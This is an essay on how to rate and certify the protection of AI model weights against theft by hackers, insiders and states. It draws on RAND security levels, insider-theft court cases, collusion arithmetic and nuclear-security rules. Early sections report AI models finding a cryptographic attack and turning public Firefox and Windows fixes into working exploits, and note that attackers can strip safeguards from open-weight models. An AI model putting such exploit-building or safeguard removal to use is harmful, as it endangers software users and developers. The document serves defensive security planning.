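HAWK is a method for signing digital messages, designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each added bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes a key about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

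Nobody was using HAWK yet, so in one sense the review process worked, but the case is still a warning about effort ratings. On the general Common Criteria scale, cutting an attack's time from more than six months to less than a week removes 18 points, which could move a product from the highest level of resistance to no level at all.

RAND's classes have a similar problem, because they set the attacker's budget but not what it buys. The HAWK attack costs ten times the limit for OC2 and a tenth of the limit for OC3. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, October 2026) reports an attack that costs even less. When programmers fix a flaw in the Firefox browser, the fix becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases.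 The attacks needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each, which is the most that RAND's scale allows an amateur to spend.

A browser attack on an employee's laptop still leaves the attacker far from the weights, but it weakens a standard defence, prompt updating. For SL3, RAND expects companies to install critical updates within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems, but they can't install an update the vendor hasn't released. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could do similar work on its own, building attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. This used to require scarce experts in reverse engineering.

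AI models are also improving at the later stages of an attack. Lyptus Research compared models with human experts on 291 hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, the best models in 2019 could handle tasks that would take a human 30 seconds, and by early 2026 they could handle tasks that would take a human about three hours. Since 2024, this task length has doubled every 5.7 months. Giving one model five times as many tokens raised its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5, so the result also depends on how much the attacker spends.

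AI hacking ability also improves in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If assessors expected a rating to last a year, such a model could cut that time by more than half as soon as it appeared.

Attackers can remove the safeguards from models they download, but the strongest models are usually closed. The delay before open models catch up therefore gives defenders some time to prepare. In October 2026, Lee and Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

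In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used a practice network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours and 32 steps to break through. GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, stalled after about 11 steps, in runs that cost an estimated $46. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model released in full in November matched a leading closed model from June on three new, better-defended networks. Neither model completed the hardest network.

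These tests probably overstate how well the models would do against a real company. In July's tests, the models started inside the network, faced no active defenders, and received no penalty for setting off alarms. A real intruder who moves carelessly may lose access within minutes.

The delay suggests roughly when a test result expires. If a red team uses the best closed model in January and fails to reach the weights, attackers with open models should have a comparable tool by July or August. After that, the January result gives little reassurance, and the assessors should repeat the test. The delay doesn't apply to attackers who already have a model as good as the red team's, whether they built it, stole it or got round its safeguards.

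Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a burst of critical flaws that became public in October 2026. Each flaw that vendors fix is one fewer for attackers to use, so breaking in could eventually become harder again. In the meantime, security teams have to install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. A rating from September would not have accounted for any of these flaws.

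Egress limits should stay effective longer than the other defences. A better hacking model can find a way in sooner and hide for longer, but it can't send data through a cable faster than the cable can carry it. Better compression or an exit the developer had overlooked would still shorten the theft. When someone publishes a better compression method, assessors can recalculate the time without attacking the company again, but they would need to search again for overlooked exits.

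## Can resistance to insiders be rated?

A burglary rating doesn't cover an employee who knows the combination, although that employee can open the safe in under a minute. The same gap would be more serious in a rating for model weights, because some of a developer's staff have to work with the weights every day.

### How banks guard against their own staff

Banks deal with dishonest or frightened employees through procedures such as *dual control*, under which no single person can open the vault. The vault may have two locks, with a different employee knowing each combination, so a dishonest cashier needs an accomplice. European safes of grade IV and above must have at least two locks, which makes dual control possible. But the grade doesn't depend on who knows the combinations, so a safe keeps its grade even if one person knows them all.

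A *time lock* keeps the vault shut until an hour that staff set in advance, even for someone with the right combination. Robbers who take the manager hostage before then can't make her open it. European testers switch the time lock off before they attack a safe, so the lock can't raise the safe's grade.

Banks also vet their staff, typically by checking criminal records and finances before hiring. Many make employees in sensitive jobs take a long, unbroken holiday, so that whoever fills in might notice fraud.

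None of this increases the time a vault resists attack in a laboratory test. To rate this, an assessor would have to visit the bank and find out who knows which combination, and the answer could change the following week.

### Who can reach the weights

Many people inside an AI company may have some route to the weights. Researchers retrain and study models, engineers run the servers that answer customers, administrators control storage and permissions, and technicians handle the machines in the data centre. Suppliers' staff may have access too. Even a cleaner's access to the building can be useful to an attacker. RAND describes how attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

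RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

Insider theft can take several forms:

- A willing thief decides to steal for money, revenge, a cause or a new job.
- An outsider bribes or threatens an employee. In 2023, American authorities arrested two Navy sailors for passing military information to China in exchange for bribes. Russia has faced accusations of threatening to kill Ukrainian intelligence officers' families unless the officers spied for it.
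- A state trains someone and gets them hired. This is slow and expensive, but many employers look for similar candidates, so a state can use an agent it trained years before it chose the target.
- An outsider takes over an employee's account. Hackers reached the US government's personnel records with a login stolen from a subcontractor.

In the last case no employee is disloyal, but the developer's systems still register a request for data from an authorised user, as in the other cases. RAND therefore expects measures against insiders to stop some hackers as well.

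Recruiting an employee is also less risky than it sounds, according to RAND, because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. They might pose as a campaign to slow AI down when they approach an employee who thinks it is advancing too fast, or offer another employee a fee to try a "demo product". Recruiters can also ask for a small favour first, such as copying one harmless file, then threaten to expose the employee unless the favours continue.

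### Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages

Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019, committed perhaps the best publicly documented theft from an AI developer. He stole trade secrets, not model weights. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took details of Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

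The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists Google's many precautions. Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, required two-factor login, and logged certain transfers of data out of its network. Software and analysts looked for suspicious patterns, such as an employee logging in from one place while their badge opened a door in another. Google let only staff who needed the sensitive files for their work open them, but that included Ding.

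In May 2022, the Google engineer began copying text from the company's files into the Notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method helped him avoid immediate detection, and the uploads went on for almost a year. The government counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai, without telling Google about either.

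Google noticed a smaller batch of uploads in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company. It searched his network history only then, and found the earlier uploads more than 19 months after the first. The evidence had been in Google's logs, but under Sandia's rule for guards, an alarm needs someone to assess it.

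On three days that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his office in the United States while Ding was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyer had argued in closing that he never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*,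 2026). Chhabria wrote that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

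The theft required only one employee with a work laptop and a note-taking program. The same method would not have worked for weights. At 3,000 characters a page, 14,000 pages of plain text come to about 42 megabytes, and a two-terabyte model is nearly 50,000 times larger. The case is better evidence about the security of the design knowledge behind models, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider far harder to contain than weights. For weights, it is more useful as evidence about detection, because the company had good logs but took a year and a half to check the relevant ones.

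### A thief in charge of the company

Peter Williams, a more senior insider, was general manager of Trenchant, the part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Over three years he stole eight components of those tools and sold them to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. His employer lost $35 million.

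*Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that Williams had "full access" to the company's secure networks and copied the tools to a portable hard drive. While L3Harris was investigating the leak, he accused another employee, whom the company fired. (Williams's lawyer says the dismissal was for other misconduct.) The FBI was in regular contact with Williams from late 2024 to the summer of 2025. So a senior insider may be able to steer the investigation as well as commit the theft, and counting locks and approvals would not measure that risk.

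Peter Williams, who pleaded guilty to selling eight exploits to Russia, had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency for several years (Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). An AI company could hardly vet its staff more thoroughly than an intelligence agency does. RAND mentions Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Such cases make it hard to treat a clean background check as a measure of resistance to insiders. They don't prove that vetting is useless, because nobody can count the thefts that rejected applicants would have committed.

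Williams received $1.3 million, slightly more than the budget RAND assigns to an OC3 operation. An OC4 operation, with $10 million, could pay seven people that much. Nobody knows how much an employee would want for a frontier model's weights, and some would hand them over for free.

### Counting accomplices

Dual control suggests rating resistance to insiders by the smallest number of people who must collude to get the weights out, which suits insiders better than a rating in minutes. The number is one if an engineer can copy the weights alone, and two if every export needs a second person's approval and there is no way around the rule.

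Suppose *N* people have access, and each is recruitable with probability *p*, independently of the others. "Recruitable" here includes those who would steal without being asked. The chance that at least one is recruitable is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

and the chance that at least two are is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> − *Np*(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>.

| People with access | Chance that each is recruitable | At least one recruitable | At least two recruitable |
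|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 5% | 99% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 26% |

At 1%, a company that cuts access from 100 people to 20 and requires two of them to act together reduces the chance from 63% to 1.7%. Either step alone would leave it at around 20%.

Requiring the two people to come from different groups also helps. If 10 administrators and 90 researchers have access and every export needs one of each, a thief must find a recruitable person in each group. The chance that both exist is 5.7%, compared with 26% if any two of the 100 are enough.

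An assessor could partly work out from the system's design how many insiders would have to collude, without a brilliant red team. But the rating has to use the lowest number for any route to the weights, just as the lowest-scoring attack decides a European safe's grade. If a developer requires three approvals for an export, but a storage engineer can read the disks directly or an old copy sits on a server that the rule doesn't cover, the number is one.

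The table gives the chance that recruitable people exist. A thief still has to find them, and each wrong approach could expose the plan. Suppose exactly one of 100 employees is recruitable, a recruiter approaches them in random order, and each person who refuses has a 10% chance of reporting it. The recruiter has about a 10% chance of reaching the right person before the first report. Real recruiters do better because they look for people with debts or grievances, and a report may not help investigators if the recruiter used a false name.

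### When two people are not independent

Multiplying to get the two-person figures doesn't work if the same event affects many employees at once. Layoffs can anger a whole team, and a dispute over how a company uses its models can convince several friends that leaking the weights would be right. A state may be able to threaten the relatives of more than one employee. Someone who has agreed to steal can also suggest a colleague who might help.

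Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis in which each employee has a 10% chance of being recruitable, and that otherwise nobody is recruitable. Each employee's overall chance of being recruitable is still 1%. With 20 people, the chance of at least one recruitable employee falls from 18% to 8.8%, because the risk is concentrated in the crisis. But the chance of at least two rises from 1.7% to 6.1%. Requiring a second person now removes less than a third of the risk, compared with about nine tenths under independence.

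The second person may not know that a theft is taking place. Ding's colleague scanned a badge as a favour, and an engineer who approves forty requests a day may approve one without reading it. A hacker who controls two employees' laptops can supply both approvals without an accomplice. The number of approvals a system requires is therefore only an upper limit on how many people must be dishonest.

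Nobody knows whether the 1% figure is right either. Court cases reveal only the thieves who were caught, and there is no good count of the employees who had the chance to steal and refused. The figure must also depend on the offer. An engineer who would ignore $10,000 might consider $5 million, and might agree to anything if a child were in danger. Staff turnover also increases the chance that at least one insider is recruitable. If 100 posts each change hands once in five years, 200 people will have held them, and at 1% each, the chance that at least one is recruitable is 87%.

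A rating could state that a theft would require two of 20 employees to collude. Converting that into "a 1.7% chance of theft" would falsely imply that the probability is known.

### What tests can measure

A red team can test an insider's route without recruiting anyone. The developer can give it an ordinary researcher's laptop, account and permissions, and ask it to get a dummy file out. RAND's list for SL3 includes tests of this kind, and SL4 adds repeated attempts, by people and by software, to extract the weights. The result is how many weeks the team needed, or that it failed, and it applies only to that job's access. A developer would need separate results for an administrator and a data-centre technician, because their access is so different.

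Testers haven't spent years learning, as a real employee has, which alarms people ignore and who approves requests without asking questions. The developer could add one of its own engineers to the team, which would make the test more realistic but also give an employee practice in stealing the weights.

Approvals are easier to test because each test is small. The security team can send unjustified requests to randomly chosen approvers and count how many they refuse. If they refuse all 59 of 59 requests, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which they approve such requests is just under 5%. The same number of clean red-team tests would give the same limit, but the fake requests take only weeks. The result covers only careless approvals, not those by an approver who has agreed to help an attacker.

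A company would have to tempt its employees to test their honesty. RAND includes "occasional employee integrity testing" at SL4. A tester might pose as a consultant, offer an employee money for an internal document, and see whether the employee accepts, refuses or reports the offer. The reporting rate is probably the most useful result, since a recruiter who has to approach many people is likely to be caught if most of them tell the security team.

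The acceptance rate is much less informative. If a company tests 20 randomly chosen employees out of 100 and all refuse, it can't rule out with 95% confidence that 12 of the 100 would have accepted. Refusing $1,000 also reveals little about how employees would respond to a bribe of $1.3 million, and a tester can't offer the larger sum very often before staff stop believing it's real.

Measuring resistance to coercion is out of the question because the company would have to threaten people, which would be cruel and in most places a crime. Milder tests, such as staged offers, still involve deceiving staff, and privacy and employment law in many countries limits covert monitoring and what an employer may do with the results. Firing someone over one staged offer would be hard to defend, because that person might never have been tempted otherwise. Frequent tests could also make staff resentful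 and easier for an attacker to recruit. A company can reduce these problems by telling staff that tests happen, using small offers and reporting only group results, but each of these steps makes the test less like a real approach.

### Limits on copying, and the people who set them

If insiders' honesty is so hard to measure, a developer may do better to depend on it less. RAND takes roughly this view, saying that security and productivity conflict much less over how many people have access if those people can reach the weights only through restricted interfaces. A researcher can then run experiments on a model without being able to download its weights.

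If a lab limits how much data each researcher can take out (an egress limit), an assessor who knows nothing about the researchers' characters can still calculate how long a group of them would need to steal a model. Under RAND's example limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, ten dishonest researchers working together would need 200 months to copy a two-terabyte model, or 12.5 months if they compressed the weights 16-fold. Even then, all ten would have to keep the secret for more than a year.

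But someone has to install the limit, repair it and raise it when the business needs more capacity. An administrator who can raise the limit from 1 gigabyte to 1,000 can undo the protection in a minute, and one who also controls the logs may be able to hide the change. So the company still has to trust someone, though far fewer people than before.

A limit on copying the weights can greatly reduce the chance that an attacker finds enough insiders to recruit. Suppose 500 researchers could each copy the weights alone, and each has a 1% chance of being recruitable. The chance that at least one is recruitable is over 99%. If a limit stops all of them and any one of 10 administrators can change it, the chance falls to 9.6%. If a change needs two of the ten, the chance that at least two are recruitable is 0.4%. The 1% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each person's recruitability is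 independent, which is doubtful for ten administrators on one team. Even so, the direction is clear enough to favour limits over trust in 500 people.

Hardware can narrow the group further. If a slow cable sets the limit, an administrator can't raise it through software and needs somebody in the data centre to replace the cable. The company can then require an administrator and a technician who report to different managers, with a guard watching the technician. For SL5, RAND wants supervised access for everyone.

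If a chief executive can order all of them to lift the limit, the number goes back to one. RAND's list for SL4 includes a security team with the power to refuse such orders. An assessor could test that too by having a senior executive demand an urgent exception and seeing whether the team refuses.

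## Can any test certify resistance to a state?

A vault test works because the testers are a fair substitute for burglars. Two professionals with power saws can do to a safe roughly what two thieves with the same tools could. Nobody has an equally good substitute for a state. A state with a large cyber programme has already paid for most of what it needs to steal a model. According to figures RAND collected, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and the US Defense Department's budget for 2020 included at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and $2.6 billion for training. The director of the FBI implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

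### The price of one more theft

Security specialists often judge a system by what an attack on it would cost, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way of taking over the Chrome browser. RAND warns that this figure is misleading for states, because they build tools and infrastructure once and use them many times. For a state, the relevant figure is the cost of one more attack.

Suppose a state spends $10 million on zero-days and the software to exploit them, and can use this capability against 50 targets. Each operation costs another $100,000 in staff time. A red team that had to build the same capability for a single exercise would spend $10.1 million, and that figure could truthfully appear in a rating based on its work. But if the state attacks all 50 targets, its average cost is $300,000 per target. Once it has the capability, each additional target costs $100,000, about 1% of the figure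 in the rating.

The state also has to allow for the risk of exposing its zero-days. If *o* is the operating cost, *q* the chance that one use exposes the capability and *K* the cost of replacing it, the expected cost of one more theft is

*m* = *o* + *qK*

| Chance that one use exposes the capability | Expected cost of one more theft |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 |
| 2% | $300,000 |
| 10% | $1.1 million |
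| 50% | $5.1 million |

A developer can't change what the state has already spent, but good monitoring raises *q*. So even a developer that can't keep a state out can make the theft more expensive by detecting it.

The smartcard scheme may get round the problem for known attacks, since its evaluators score the effort of repeating an attack separately from the effort of finding it. They can't score attacks they don't know about, and outsiders don't know which attacks a state has. RAND expects capable attackers to have several unreported flaws at any time. An AI developer runs thousands of programs, and even one program can have many serious flaws. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, the encryption software that had the Heartbleed flaw. If a state had found only a quarter of them, each two years before anyone reported it, it would have had slightly more than one available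 at a time, on average.

### What a red team can't bring

States have sometimes developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and a red team can't try a method it has never heard of. The record of past thefts doesn't help much either, because most intrusions by well-resourced attackers go undetected for years.

A state may also tamper with equipment before the developer receives it. RAND's list of supply-chain attacks covers equipment and services a company buys, outside code it builds into its own, and vendors that hold its information. If an agency alters a network card at the factory, a red team could work in the data centre for 12 weeks without suspecting the card. Testers can take sample cards apart, but they would have to know what to look for, and the agency may have altered only one card in a thousand.

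Some states can order people to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. If a developer has staff, suppliers or rented servers in a country with such a law, an official may obtain by legal order what a hacker would have to steal. A red team can't test this directly because it can't issue legal orders, but an assessor can check what people in that country would be able to hand over.

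RAND's list of routes to the weights also includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry group called the SL5 Task Force, would require guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is lying open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in GSA-approved containers. In five minutes, two intruders could force open a container that only just meets GSA's Class 5 requirement, so other barriers would have to provide the rest of the delay. An exercise can measure these response times and delays for a small group of intruders, but it can't show that private guards would hold off an army.

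Cost is another obstacle. A state's operation in OC5, RAND's top class, can cost up to $1 billion. Showing that the chance of a break-in is below 5% takes 59 tests without one, so the testing could cost $59 billion.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that developers can hire red teams to imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, often at a high price, but that no commercial service can fully simulate OC5. Several of them work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers and, as they disclose, could profit from their recommendations. That is some reason to be cautious about their call for new red-teaming standards, but less reason to doubt their admission that existing services fall short.

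### Giving testers a state's advantages

A test can leave out the part of the attack that only a state could carry out. Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the red team an employee's credentials, the network access a zero-day would provide, entry to the building and full knowledge of the design, then measuring how much further the team gets. For example, the result might be that ten people who started with an administrator's account failed to copy the weights in 12 weeks. This result is conditional, but it doesn't depend on the testers finding their own zero-day.

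It is hard to choose which layers of security to open for the testers in advance. RAND's list for SL5, the level meant to stop OC5 operations, calls for eight independent layers. Two of the eight can fail together in 28 ways and three in 56, and each combination would need its own exercise. Opening all eight at the start would reveal nothing, because the testers would certainly succeed.

The layers also have to be independent. If a state has a 50% chance of getting through each of eight independent layers, its chance of getting through all of them is 0.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.4%. But if there is also a 10% chance that it can defeat every layer because it has tampered with a chip they all rely on, its overall chance is at least 10%, and a ninth layer that relies on the same chip would barely change that.

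Governments could also lend their own hackers for testing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against important AI systems, led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. The teams would use real zero-days, physical intrusion and methods that commercial testers can't replicate. These exercises are probably the closest anyone could come to testing resistance to a state the way vaults are tested against burglars.

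A test by an American intelligence agency would still have limits. An agency that uses a valuable zero-day in an exercise risks exposing it, just as it would in a real operation, so it has a reason to save its best tools. The developer needs enough detail to repair what the agency found, but the agency wants to keep its methods secret. The exercise also tests the network only against what American agencies can do. Chinese or Russian agencies may know different flaws, so a network that withstood the NSA could still fall to them.

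### Making the target small enough to examine

Testing is a poor way to find every weakness in a system with billions of lines of code. If the security of the weights depends on only a very small system, engineers may be able to examine all of it.

Gekker and colleagues describe a *secure weight module*, a proposed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside a tamper-resistant case. Today's confidential computing relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. Its chip would keep the weights in a separate memory, connected to the rest of the chip by fixed pathways, and outsiders could only send requests and receive answers.

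A device this simple might suit *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property, such as never sending weights to the output. Unlike a red-team test that finds nothing, a proof covers every possible input, including those no tester has thought of. But the proof applies only to the design, so someone still has to check that the factory built what the engineers verified. It also covers only the properties they wrote down. Roche's attack on the Infineon chip used timing, which a proof about the chip's answers alone would not have covered.

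Nobody has built such a module. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete device to take several years. Customers could still copy some of the model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on the answers the module has to give.

The Task Force's draft uses the same idea on a larger scale. It would put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network with no outside connection. Only approved and digitally signed programs could run there, and a physical limit on bandwidth would hold back the weights even if every other defence failed. An assessor can check that limit without knowing what zero-days a state has.

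A limit on outgoing data would suit a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the main case the Task Force has in mind. A popular chatbot sends out far too much data to work under such a limit.

### Making theft too expensive or too obvious

A state that can steal a model may still decide not to. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of exposure brought the expected cost of a theft to $300,000. If exposure also led to sanctions costing the state $500 million, the expected cost would rise to $10.3 million, more than the state spent building the capability.

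The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the top priority in AI security. The United States has not made clear how it would respond to the theft of a private company's model. It usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation, but publishing convincing proof is harder, so the thief can deny involvement. Announcing that a model is a national asset could also encourage other states to steal it.

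A rating could support deterrence by recording how conspicuous the easiest successful attack would be, much as the European safe standard gives noisy tools a higher coefficient. A state that sends deceptive emails to a company every week might never send soldiers. If the only remaining way to get the weights is to storm a building, the developer is much better protected, even though such an attack would succeed.

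But deterrence depends on what the model is worth. The Task Force expects models that can automate AI research to be so valuable that states will have strong reasons to steal them. An expected cost of $10.3 million would not discourage a state that thinks the model is worth billions.

### Is SL5 possible?

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It left out measures that would need novel research, but engineers still had to develop several of the measures it listed. RAND also expected companies to need help from the national security community.

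Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures were enough to secure a system against every attacker. Others claimed that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, an SL5 label would serve no purpose. Neither group had a public test to support its view.

By 2026, Gekker and colleagues had estimated that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. The Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. This is slightly more optimistic than Gekker and colleagues' estimate, since five years from the Task Force's founding would be 2030.

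The Task Force's March 2026 draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant data centres can withstand a state. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips still fall short of what SL5 would require, partly because their makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

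Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable state attackers. He wants the US government to spend tens of billions of dollars on data centres that can do both.

Some people worked on more than one of these sources. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study and is a senior author of Gekker's study, and the Task Force thanks Gekker for contributing to its draft. The sources' agreement that SL5 is still years away is therefore weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be. Still, the contributors' only obvious reason to understate what is already possible is the wish to attract money and attention to the problem. The December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic support the same conclusion.

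### Who defends a reactor against an enemy state?

American nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1960s. Some people feared that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, and a power company could hardly be expected to fight off a foreign air force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (10 CFR 50.13, 1967) therefore does not require plants to take measures specifically against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". A separate Commission rule, *Attacks and destructive acts*, extends this exemption to newer kinds of licence and to standard reactor designs.

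Nuclear plants still have to defend against the design basis threat, the set of attackers that mock assaults imitate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) defines this threat by what attackers can do, whatever their nationality or sponsor. It sets the threat at the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to defeat, partly because the law reserves the most powerful weapons for the military and the police.

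Some commenters on the rule wanted a clear line between the operator's duties and the government's. The commission replied that a fixed line was "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred joint planning, with plants making arrangements with local police and reporting attacks so that federal help can come. The commission expects guards to keep fighting if a larger force attacks, but with "a graded reduction in effectiveness".

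Defining attackers by capability, as RAND's scale already does, would suit AI developers too, because a company under attack often can't tell a criminal group from an intelligence agency. An egress limit would also give a developer something like a graded reduction in effectiveness, because it still slows a thief who has beaten every other defense.

The exemption itself would work badly for AI. Aircraft from Cuba would have had to get past the US military to reach a reactor in Florida, but a foreign agency can connect to an AI company's network without passing any government defences. Excusing developers from defending against states would therefore leave nobody to do it, unless the government took on specific duties in return.

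A reasonable division would make the developer responsible for what a private company can build and control, including isolation, limits on copying, monitoring and prompt reports of attacks. The government would provide what only it can, such as classified warnings, deeper background checks, counterintelligence, testers who can use a state's methods, and a response to theft. For the most dangerous models, it might also provide the site. Nevo proposes government-owned data centres run as public-private partnerships, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

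The nuclear rules also show how such a division can go wrong. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, argued in a legal brief that the threat should not depend on what private guards can reasonably defend against. An AI rule that stopped at SL3 because companies can reach it in a year would face the same objection, since a thief's abilities don't depend on what the developer can afford.

Pressure to reduce costs also continues after a rule is in place. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposes to replace some detailed physical security rules with broader performance criteria. The Commission expects the package that includes this change to save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. Performance criteria are closer to an effort rating than a checklist is, but they protect a plant only if the tests behind them are demanding.

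### When the threat is the developer's own government

RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights in secret. It warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect them in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations.

Most of the replies above rely on a friendly government. If the government is the threat, it won't impose sanctions on itself, and an agency that tests a developer's defences also learns how to defeat them. Officials who vet the staff can help the state's own agents get hired, and a government-owned data centre already gives the state control of the machines.

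Counting the insiders who would have to collude is also much less useful against a state that can compel them by law. If a theft requires an administrator, a technician and a guard to cooperate, a single legal order can cover all three, and they can obey it without being disloyal. A security team that would refuse an improper order from the chief executive may have no right to refuse an order from a court.

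Protection from one's own government isn't always desirable. A government may need to inspect a dangerous model or stop a company from misusing it, and few people would want a developer to be beyond the reach of the courts. An engineer's assessment of how hard it would be for the state to take the weights doesn't settle when the state should be allowed to take them.

A developer that wants to prevent one government from acting alone could divide control between countries. Gekker and colleagues note that who holds a secure weight module's keys has significant policy implications. If using the weights required keys from people in two countries, an order in one country would not be enough to use them. The government could seize the module, but if the module erased its keys when opened, only unreadable data would remain. But the government could also ban the arrangement, or order the company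 to hand over the weights before loading them into the module.

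## What would a certificate for weight security say, and who could issue it?

Testers can measure some of the defences around a model's weights, such as a limit on outgoing data, but can only form an opinion about others, such as resistance to attack by a state. An accurate certificate would have to distinguish the measurements from the opinions, which takes more room than a label like "TL-15" provides.

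### A specimen certificate

The certificate below is an example with a fictional developer, model and results. Only the developer's own researchers use this model, so a tight egress limit is practical.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System covered | Model A (2 terabytes) and its training checkpoints, in one data hall with a main and a management network | inspected |
| What counts as theft | 30 gigabytes of dummy weights leave the hall | set in advance |
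| Attacker class | OC3, without bribery or threats: ten experienced professionals, up to $1 million | set in advance |
| Access and tools given | designs and source code; the best AI model on sale; a researcher's account (trial 1) or an administrator's (trials 2 and 3) | recorded |
| Effort spent | trial 1: 120 person-weeks; trial 2: 20; trial 3: 40 | measured |
| What the testers reached | trial 1: the weights, in week 9, but only 2 gigabytes left the hall before the security team noticed; trial 2: 30 gigabytes left through the management network; trial 3, after a repair: nothing left | measured |
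| Egress limit | 25,000 bits per second, so 30 gigabytes take at least 111 days | calculated |
| Insiders | a theft needs an administrator and a technician to collude | judged from the design |
| Attacks excluded | bribery, threats, tampered equipment, legal orders, armed assault, distillation, all OC4 and OC5 operations | stated |
| Conditions assumed | staff assess every alarm within 15 minutes and install critical updates within seven days | inspected |
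| Testers | a private firm that a regulator chose and the developer paid | stated |
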